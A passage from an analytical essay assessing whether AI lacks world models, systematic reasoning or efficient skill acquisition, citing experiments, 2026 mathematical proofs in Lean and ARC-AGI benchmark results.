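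The other May paper, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested several world models on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time in situations like those in its training data. In a harder version of the test, it succeeded 50.8% of the time with the usual colours, 12% with a different agent colour and 6% with a different background colour. A system that had learned to ignore irrelevant detail would not be expected to fail this way. A month later, *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, proposed a model that adapts during use, because planning can fail when a frozen model is used in new conditions.

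Maes and colleagues also found that the size of a model's prediction errors was a poor guide to whether its plans would succeed. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, LeCun and Balestriero reported in October 2026 that a small, well-trained model represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. If this result, LeCun's most recent, holds up, it is a good argument against relying on size, but given what Maes and colleagues found, a better representation does not guarantee better actions.

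LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has shown less. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, and in June it had about a dozen staff and no product. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) quotes its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, as saying in September that it was still in a "research and building phase". LeCun lists New York University as his affiliation on both May papers, so it is hard to tell how far AMI's own systems have progressed.

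LeCun's slides trace world models to control theory in the early 1960s, and JEPA dates from 2022. If JEPA is the right approach, the central idea may already exist, leaving researchers to make it work. LeCun doesn't quite believe this, since he told Manyika that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are still necessary.

### World models inside language models

Even if AI needs a world model, developers may not have to design one. Representing the world helps a model predict text about it, so training alone might produce a world model. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, took roughly this position in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered. He pointed to internal circuits for mathematics that nobody had programmed, and to Olympiad problems that models solved without having seen them in training.

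In 2022, in the best-known experiment on this question, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which showed that it was using this representation. The model had never been given the rules or a picture of the board, so a model trained only to predict the next token can build a world model, at least of a simple world.

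Such models can also be badly flawed. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in New York. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its output contained impossible streets, and its performance dropped sharply when they introduced detours. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) tested models that combine language with vision. They did little better than chance at telling motion paths apart, and tended to judge that blue objects move faster than green ones. Those models are older than the best ones of 2026, so their exact scores matter less than the kind of error they made. The colour error closely resembles LeWorldModel's trouble with colours, which suggests that neither approach reliably separates how things move from how they look.

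Video generators also challenge LeCun's claim that predicting pixels does not work. OpenAI's Sora developed some grasp of three-dimensional space and of objects continuing to exist when out of view, without being explicitly taught either. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written prompt into a world that a user can explore in real time. But a video can look right and still get the physics wrong. *WorldBench* (2026) found that leading models show a ball following a plausible curve but do not accelerate it at the correct 9.8 metres per second squared.

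Dreamer, also from DeepMind, may be more awkward for LeCun. It learns partly by reconstructing pixels, then practises inside its own compressed model of the environment. Silicon Sands News notes that it mastered more than 150 control tasks with one configuration and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. So training on pixels can produce a world model good enough to act on, at least in simulated environments. The comparison with Cosmos suggests that JEPA is more efficient, which is a weaker claim than LeCun's.

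### Software agents and the house cat

LLM-based agents now carry out long programming projects, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they cannot plan. They may succeed partly because they can run a program, read the error message, undo the change and try something else, so they can often find out what an action does instead of predicting it. A robot that drops a plate cannot undo the mistake. LeCun's argument should therefore apply most strongly where mistakes are serious or permanent, including in some computer work, such as changing a live database.

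In July 2026 LeCun replied to the enthusiasm about LLMs with examples he has used for years. He said there are no fully self-driving cars, no domestic robots, and no machine that can do what a 10-year-old or even a house cat can do. He is right about cars by the standard he sets, Level 5, which means driving anywhere a person could. Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only within set areas, which is Level 4.

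The claim about household robots needs more qualification. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they made mistakes. Their control system, π0.5, started from a pre-trained model of language and images, so the kind of model LeCun calls a dead end is already part of some of the more capable robots. Legged robots can also run and do backflips, but they lack a cat's ability to enter an unfamiliar room, judge a jump it has never made, adjust when a shelf wobbles, and do this all day without supervision.

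The gap LeCun describes is therefore real, but it is largely in physical competence. AI research takes place mostly on computers, where agents can test their ideas easily. If so, a missing world model could delay household robots for years without delaying the automation of AI research. It would still delay human-level AI as Hassabis defines it, because his definition includes physical skill.

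## Marcus's argument that systematic reasoning is missing

Gary Marcus argues that the missing ability is systematicity, the ability to apply a rule to any suitable content, including new combinations. For example, someone who learns a new verb can immediately understand an instruction to do it twice, or to do it after lunch. Marcus argues that neural networks do not reliably learn this ability from examples, and that AI also needs explicit symbols like those in algebra and computer programs. If he is right, the gap would obstruct programming, mathematics and AI research itself as well as physical tasks, so it would be a better reason than a missing world model to expect a delay.

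### An argument from 1988

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the original case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In their view, this is because thoughts have parts, which the mind combines using rules that apply whatever the parts are. A neural network need not work like this, and a researcher could build one that handles the first sentence but not the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued that a network either treats the parts as interchangeable, in which case it is just a new way of building a symbol system, or cannot explain human thought.

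To use a rule such as "if X loves Y, then Y is loved by X", a system must keep track of who currently fills each role, which is called variable binding. A programmer does this by writing X = "John". It is less obvious how to do it in a neural network, because if the units for "John", "Mary" and "loves" are all active, the pattern is the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, published a solution in 1990. Each person and each role gets a vector (a list of numbers). Multiplying every number in one vector by every number in another gives a table, written with the symbol ⊗, and the sentence is the sum of two tables:

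John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved

If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying this sum by "lover" removes the second term and leaves exactly John. So networks can bind variables, but it was still unclear whether they would learn to do so from examples.

### Copying even numbers

One of the simplest examples in Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) is a network that learns to copy four-digit binary numbers. It has one input unit and one output unit for each digit. Every training example is an even number, so the last digit is always 0. The network learns to output 0010 when the input is 0010, and 1100 when the input is 1100. But when the input is 1111, which a person would easily copy, the network outputs 1110.

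The reason lies in how training adjusts each weight:

change in weight = learning rate × error at the output × activity of the input

The last input is 0 in every training example, so the weights leading out of it never change. The last output unit learns to output 0 whatever the other digits are, because that has always been correct. Training for longer or on more even numbers doesn't help. The network learns to produce each digit separately and doesn't learn the general rule that the output equals the input.

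One repair is to make all four digits share the same weights. The network then learns to copy the first three digits and can copy the fourth as well. But the designer has built in the assumption that digits are alike, much as the designers of convolutional networks built in the assumption that an object's position doesn't matter.

Transformers have a version of this repair. They apply the same weights at every position in a text, and they can copy any word from one place to another. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that sufficiently large language models also learn to bind variables. When a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, the model attaches matching numerical tags to each shape and its colour. When the researchers altered the tags, the model mixed up which colour went with which shape. Nobody had designed these tags, so scaling up the transformer was enough,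 at least for simple binding.

Marcus has always kept a role for learning in his proposals. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), which he wrote a few months before GPT-3 came out, calls for hybrid systems that combine learning with symbols, a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, explicit reasoning, and internal models of the situation at hand.

### Jumping twice

The best-known test of systematicity came from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their dataset, SCAN, has about 20,000 commands in a miniature language, and the network has to translate each one into a list of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, the family to which LSTMs belong, and changed which commands they held back for testing. The network that did best overall got these results:

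| What was new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random selection of commands | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | about 14% |
| Combinations containing "turn left" | about 90% |
| Combinations containing "jump" | under 0.1% |

In the "jump" test, the network was trained many times on "jump" alone, as well as on "walk twice", "run twice" and thousands of similar commands, but it still could not do "jump twice". It did better with "turn left" because the training data also combined that action with others, in commands such as "walk left".

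Larger models made this look less like a fundamental limit. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples of how to break a command into simpler ones. It solved more than 99% of SCAN, including the long sequences, but it wrote its answers in a compressed Python notation that a short script expanded.

Lake and Baroni then showed, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), that a small ordinary transformer could also learn to be systematic. They changed the training instead of the network. In each of many thousands of short exercises, made-up words had new meanings, which the network had to work out from a handful of examples. Memorising the meanings didn't help, because they changed from one exercise to the next. On a test of this kind, 25 people got about 81% of the answers right and the network did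 about equally well, while GPT-4 got at most 58%. The same method cut errors on SCAN's "jump" test to below 1%, but it failed completely on longer sequences.

A supporter of Marcus can fairly object that the researchers generated the exercises from algebraic rules, so the symbolic structure came from the training data. But the result still counts against premise 3, because designing better exercises is much closer to ordinary engineering than to developing a new theory of thought.

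### Apple's two papers

By 2024 the argument was about LLMs. Apple researchers led by Iman Mirzadeh built *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by turning 100 school mathematics problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They made 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. A model that had learned the rule behind a problem should do equally well whatever the numbers are, but accuracy fell by 0.3% to 9.2%. The smaller drops mean little, since chance alone can move a score of 95% on 100 questions by about two points either way.

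The team's other change, adding a remark that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer, lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and got 185. Accuracy fell by 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and by over 65% for the weakest performer. This suggests that the models, like pupils, partly matched problems to familiar patterns in which every number gets used, instead of reasoning through them.

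*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could adjust. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped, and this is the finding hardest to reconcile with the view that these models can follow a rule.

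A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed Claude as co-author and made two main objections. The first was that the models had run out of space to write down their moves and could solve a 15-disc puzzle if allowed to answer with a program. The second was that Apple's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three have no solution. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke containing mistakes, but the point about unsolvable puzzles was correct.

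The point about space is only partly right. At ten tokens a move, solving ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limit of 64,000. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight discs, even when allowed to work in stages.

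This failure doesn't show that the models lacked the rule. Under LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing all 1,023 moves without a mistake. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves on paper. Apple's result is good evidence that these networks carried out long procedures unreliably, which is a weaker claim than Marcus's.

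### Ways to combine networks with symbols

A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs, and there are several quite different ways to do it.

One way to combine a neural network with a symbolic program is to have the program run the search and the network guide it. In AlphaGo, a network suggested promising moves and a program explored their consequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is similar. A deduction program derives everything that follows from a diagram, and if that doesn't produce a proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems.

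Other researchers put the logic inside the network, as Smolensky did with his tables, or use rules to generate the training data, as Lake and Baroni did. In the most widely used design, which is simpler, an LLM writes a program or a formal proof, another program runs or checks it, and the LLM tries again using the error messages.

Theorem proving has moved towards this last design. In 2022, an OpenAI neural network that worked with a formal system solved challenging olympiad problems only occasionally. In a July discussion on the Lean community's chat forum (2025), Justin Asher contrasted provers trained through search, in the style of DeepMind's game-playing programs, with the newer approach of teaching an LLM to write proofs in Lean.

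### The proofs of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved a famous problem about fluids by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 autonomous agents running on an unreleased model found the proof, and Lean checked it. On October 6 the company released several hundred more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are extremely hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) reports that this proof has a Lean certificate, as do some, but not all, of the other results.

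A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves the right statement. Two of the programs that checked the code have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof, so a bug in Lean is no longer a serious worry. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who first said the written version was 250,000 pages long, later called that figure a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

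A proof of that length is a severe test of systematicity. Every lemma has variables, and using it means substituting the right object for each one, usually in a combination that nobody has written down before. The networks Lake and Baroni tested in 2018 failed on a much simpler combination, "jump twice". Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem may be an even cleaner test, because people had already supplied the mathematical ideas. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, turned the known proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

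These systems relied on Lean and on people to different degrees. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will add more Lean versions as it obtains them, so the model had finished some of these arguments before Lean had accepted complete versions of them.

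Marcus thinks current AI could not have found the Riemann proof alone. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) stresses how much the work depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people built up over years. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was amazing but did not generalise to much else. Marcus is right about Alpöge's role, but the October results do not fit the general claim that AI needs months of expert guidance to do hard mathematics.

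### Whether the idea was found or never missing

If an LLM that calls a proof checker is neurosymbolic, Marcus can say that the industry adopted the idea he said was missing. He argued this in 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, after companies let their models run code. His case is better than his critics usually admit. Networks working alone failed at long procedures such as the Tower of Hanoi, and the difficulty largely disappears when a model can write and run a short program. Lean and Mathlib look a lot like the explicit reasoning and large store of abstract knowledge he asked for in 2020.

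The record of corrections also supports Marcus. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one did not survive scrutiny. Even a model that works without a checker may have learned to reason from a checker's rewards during training.

People who think nothing was missing can point out that programming languages and proof checkers existed decades before LLMs, and that only a network able to use them was new. Writing Lean is itself a symbolic task, since the variables have to match and the computer rejects the code if even one is misplaced. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary language, without a proof checker. That is hard to explain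 if networks cannot reason systematically on their own.

A checker can only select from what the network produces. If one attempt in ten at a lemma is correct, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success, which the checker will identify. If only one attempt in a trillion is correct, the checker is almost no help. So the network must already have been fairly good at applying rules, and checking its work with Lean made it reliable over millions of lines.

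Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably be unmoved, since they could say that a network that binds variables has become a symbol system. They may be right, but that is a dispute about how to describe the network, and it doesn't affect when transformative AI arrives. Connecting an LLM to an existing checker and training it on the results is ordinary engineering by almost any standard, which counts against premise 3. Whether the missing piece was real but already existed, as on Marcus's account, or was never missing, as on his opponents', systematic reasoning is no longer a good reason to expect a long wait, at least where a computer can check the work.

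Marcus also makes the broader claim that AGI needs new architectures, whether or not they use symbols. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has said he would bet on another architecture that is as big an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM. Marcus treats this as a concession in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. But the transformer added no explicit symbols, so Altman could be right without strengthening the case for hybrid systems.

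Marcus's better remaining argument is that a method that depends on Lean may not carry over to medicine, business and robotics, which mostly lack the exact test of success that mathematics has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, partly agrees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", which for Yudkowsky includes making AI better at making AI. Researchers can test much of AI research by training a model and measuring how well it performs, but a large training run takes weeks and the score can mislead. How far the success in mathematics carries over to AI research therefore depends more on how quickly and accurately researchers can test an idea than on whether networks can bind variables.

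## Chollet's argument that efficient skill acquisition is missing

Developers can train a network to do many things if they have enough examples or a computer that can check the answers. François Chollet, a software engineer who was at Google when he first made his argument, regards this as weak evidence of intelligence. He thinks AI lacks the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, from little practice and little built-in knowledge. People do this when they learn an unfamiliar board game and play it passably an hour later. A system that couldn't do it would be good only at work its developers had prepared it for, which excludes a lot of research.

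Chollet also turned his claim into a series of public tests, so its record is easier to check than that of LeCun's or Marcus's claims. AI systems now do well on all three versions of the tests, and people disagree about what caused the improvement.

### Buying skill with data

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess to separate skill from intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have written the skill in or produced it with millions of practice games. He argues that unlimited data or built-in knowledge lets developers give a system any level of skill, even if the system still can't cope with anything new.

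He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into skill at unfamiliar tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system handles new situations after training on a task. Priors are the part of the solution it contained before training. Experience is the relevant new information it received during training, excluding noise and needless repetition. Generalization difficulty is how far the behaviour that works in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training. The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it and averages over the possible courses of training.

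Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, but specifying that program takes only 400 more bits given a system's starting code. The system's priors are then 0.6, because its starting code already supplies 60% of the solution.

Two hypothetical systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first needs experience of 0.4, so its intelligence is (1 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs experience of 0.9, so its intelligence is (1 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. They would score the same on a test of final skill, but by this formula the first is twice as intelligent. If developers had given a system the complete answer in advance, the task's difficulty for that system would be zero, and so would its intelligence on the task.

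Chollet's formula takes only information into account, though he says another version might include computation and energy. Nobody can calculate the formula's value exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. His practical substitute was a test that gives everyone very little to practise on.

### A puzzle and a search for its rule

The original test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), has 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 of them private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair showing the pattern before a change and the other showing it after. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and draw the exact result for a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules use only concepts that psychologists think people have at birth or soon after, such as objects that persist, small numbers,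 simple geometry and agents with goals.

Here is an invented puzzle of this kind, smaller than most real ones. The digits stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell.

```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
2 0 0      0 0 0       5 3 0      0 0 0       4 0 8
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0       0 0 0  ->  0 3 0       0 6 0  ->  ?
0 0 0      0 0 2       0 7 0      0 7 5       9 0 0
```

Program search solves a puzzle by looking for a short program that reproduces the examples. Suppose the available operations are to mirror the grid from left to right, mirror it from top to bottom, give it a quarter turn clockwise, give it a half turn, push everything to the right, and drop everything to the bottom. That makes six one-step programs and 36 two-step programs. Of these 42, 16 reproduce the first example, and the shortest of them is the half turn. Only two also reproduce the second example: mirror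 from left to right and then drop, or drop and then mirror. These always give the same result, which for the test grid is:

```
0 0 0
0 0 4
8 6 9
```

The half turn illustrates generalization difficulty. It was the simplest program that fit the first example, but it gave the wrong output for the next grid. For this reason, Chollet warned against simply choosing the shortest program that fits the examples seen so far.

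Trying every program soon becomes impossible as programs get longer. With b operations, there are b^k programs of k steps. A language rich enough for real puzzles might have 100 operations, which gives 10 billion five-step programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second would finish in under three hours. There are 10^20 ten-step programs, and the same computer would need about three million years to test them all.

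A neural network can help by predicting which operation comes next. If it gives the right operation a 50% chance at every step, sampling from its predictions will find a ten-step program after about 1,000 attempts on average. People seem to do something similar, since nobody who looks at the puzzle above considers all 42 programs. But as with proofs in Lean, this works only if the network sometimes proposes the right step, which is least likely when a puzzle is unlike anything in its training data.

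In 2019 Chollet sketched a solver along these lines. Researchers would first write a special language for grid puzzles with the basic concepts built in, a step he thought critical to progress on general AI. A program would then generate candidates in that language and rank them by a criterion that might be learned. LLMs later made the special language optional, because they can write candidate programs in Python, run them on the examples and correct the errors. SOAR, one of the systems ARC Prize honoured in 2025, also trained an LLM on records of its own searches and solved up to 52% of the original puzzles.

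### From GPT-3 to a 91% score

Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. In 2024 it began a $1 million competition to find out whether AGI needs new ideas (ARC Prize, 2024). LLM scores at the time suggested that AGI did need them. GPT-3 had solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024, after four years of rapid scaling.

That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the public practice puzzles, which the rules allow. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as calling the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". LLMs that answer without reasoning first still did badly on these puzzles in March 2026, so larger models alone had not closed the gap. Training models to reason at length had closed most of it, and people already disagreed about whether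 this training was a new idea.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. People typically spent a little over two minutes on each puzzle they tried. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24.03% on the private puzzles, at about $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The winning systems can run offline, without calling a large commercial model.

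*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that systems with similar scores can differ in cost by more than a thousandfold. It also finds that the best systems combine program search with further adaptation to each puzzle.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which has no neural network. It keeps a population of candidate programs, varies them, and favours short ones that make few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors for basic concepts such as objects and symmetry guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Each puzzle cost $0.000035, over 5,000 times cheaper than the best entries of 2025. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

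So program search can do some of this work alone, and it finds answers that a network misses. But it scores far below 91%, and Case and Danger don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic methods.

### Games without stated rules

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. At each turn the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules, the goal or what the objects are. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a human baseline, and a system that matches or beats the baseline on every level gets 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

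At first, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts and found that a model often correctly identified what an action had just done but formed a false theory of the game from it. This failure looks a lot like the missing world model that LeCun describes.

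Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives results on games outside the public set.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | no result |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | no result |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A provider adapter uses the developer's own software to preserve the model's reasoning between moves. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

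ARC Prize began to report both kinds of result after a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of truncating it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

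ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When the games were launched, Chollet had argued that a true AGI shouldn't need task-specific human guidance, since ordinary people manage without it. Such guidance can transfer poorly to new tasks. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder reported at the time, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

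### Models that write down the rules

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that comes close to the kind of solver Chollet had in mind. The model first identifies the objects in the grid and chooses which of their properties to track. It then writes a program that predicts how these change after each action, and checks the program against every move it has made so far. If the predictions match, it uses the program to search for a winning sequence of moves without taking actions in the real game. When the game does something the program didn't predict, the model revises the program.

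For example, a model might write the rule that an arrow action moves the blue square one cell unless a wall blocks it. If the square later passes through a yellow wall, the rule must be wrong, and the model can test whether colour is the reason. Any error in the rule shows up as a failed prediction, whereas a model that only chose plausible next moves could keep a mistaken theory for a long time.

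With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%. For both figures, the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, the software around the model had a very large effect. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13%, 38% or 95% on the same games, depending on that software.

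The Duke University test with Opus 4.6 is a reason for some caution, since Schema's designers could study the public games. The September result is better evidence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, without Schema, turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By September the model did by itself what people had to arrange from outside in July, much as chain-of-thought prompting began as a user's trick and later became part of training.

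Astra also cost less to run when it reasoned longer. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at its highest reasoning effort. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000 because it needed more moves. Both runs were expensive compared with a person. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

### Whether program search was the missing idea

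These results suggest that Chollet was right about the method. He proposed in 2019 that a solver should write programs, test them on examples and keep the ones that generalize, which is close to what Schema does. Astra's private notation suggests that explicit rules help models even when nobody requires them. The scores of 0% and 5% on the first version correctly indicated that pre-training on more text would not be enough.

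Chollet was less right about where the programs would come from. The critical step in his sketch was a special language with basic human concepts built in, but the LLM-based systems mostly did without one. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, told ARC Prize earlier in the year that hand-crafted tools had made its agent worse and that better base models had helped. This is what Sutton's bitter lesson would predict. Program search, like proof checking, was an old idea that became useful only once networks were good enough to use it.

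People who think LLMs needed no new idea can point to the results on ARC Prize's standard harness, which has no adapter and no program-writing routine. OpenAI's models went from 7.78% in July to 70.3% in December under those conditions. OpenAI's customers could already turn on the setting that keeps a model's reasoning between moves, and it would be odd to call that a conceptual breakthrough. Their case is weaker for the years before 2024, when scaling alone achieved little on the first version of the test. Progress on these tests needed at least one new idea if reasoning models count as one.

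For timelines, how quickly the gap closed matters more than which of these two accounts is right. It took five years for a model to do well on the first version, about 20 months for a competition entry to pass 90% on the second, and about six months for a model with an adapter to reach 99.9% on the third. The systems and conditions differ, so this isn't a clean trend. But if these tests measure the missing ability, it arrived soon after developers had reasoning models, which counts heavily against premise 4.

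### What the scores leave out

The remaining defence of Chollet's position is that the tests don't measure what his definition describes. He wrote in 2019 that his hopes for ARC were "highly speculative" and might fail if ARC could be solved by shortcuts that need no intelligence. He compared them to the hope in the 1970s that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle risks measuring skill at those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

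Developers have also had years to practise for the tests. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributes the earlier gains to this practice, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's own technical report, raises the problem of contamination, in which benchmark material gets into a model's training data. Keeping puzzles private limits the problem but can't eliminate it, because a developer can generate any number of similar puzzles to train on.

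ARC has a deeper problem under the formula. It keeps experience small by showing only a few examples of each puzzle, but it can't keep priors small for a model that has already read trillions of words. Chollet anticipated this and said that researchers shouldn't use such a test on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the basic human concepts it assumes. By that rule, an LLM's score on ARC never measured its intelligence in his sense, either when it was 0% or when it was 100%.

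Small networks with no earlier training are a fairer test of the definition, and they do much worse. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles. It solved 44% of the first version's public test puzzles but only 7% of the second's. Vakde argues that the tests are still far from solved if the aim is to learn from little data. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard by December 2026, so this gap is closing too, though more slowly.

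Efficient learning in the strict sense may therefore still be missing, but it is harder to show that transformative AI needs it. Developers pay for an LLM's vast training once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for. If those copies can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, it matters little in practice that they started with far more knowledge. The strict definition matters more for work where no large body of related data exists, such as a new kind of laboratory experiment, because developers can't use training to give the model the relevant prior knowledge.

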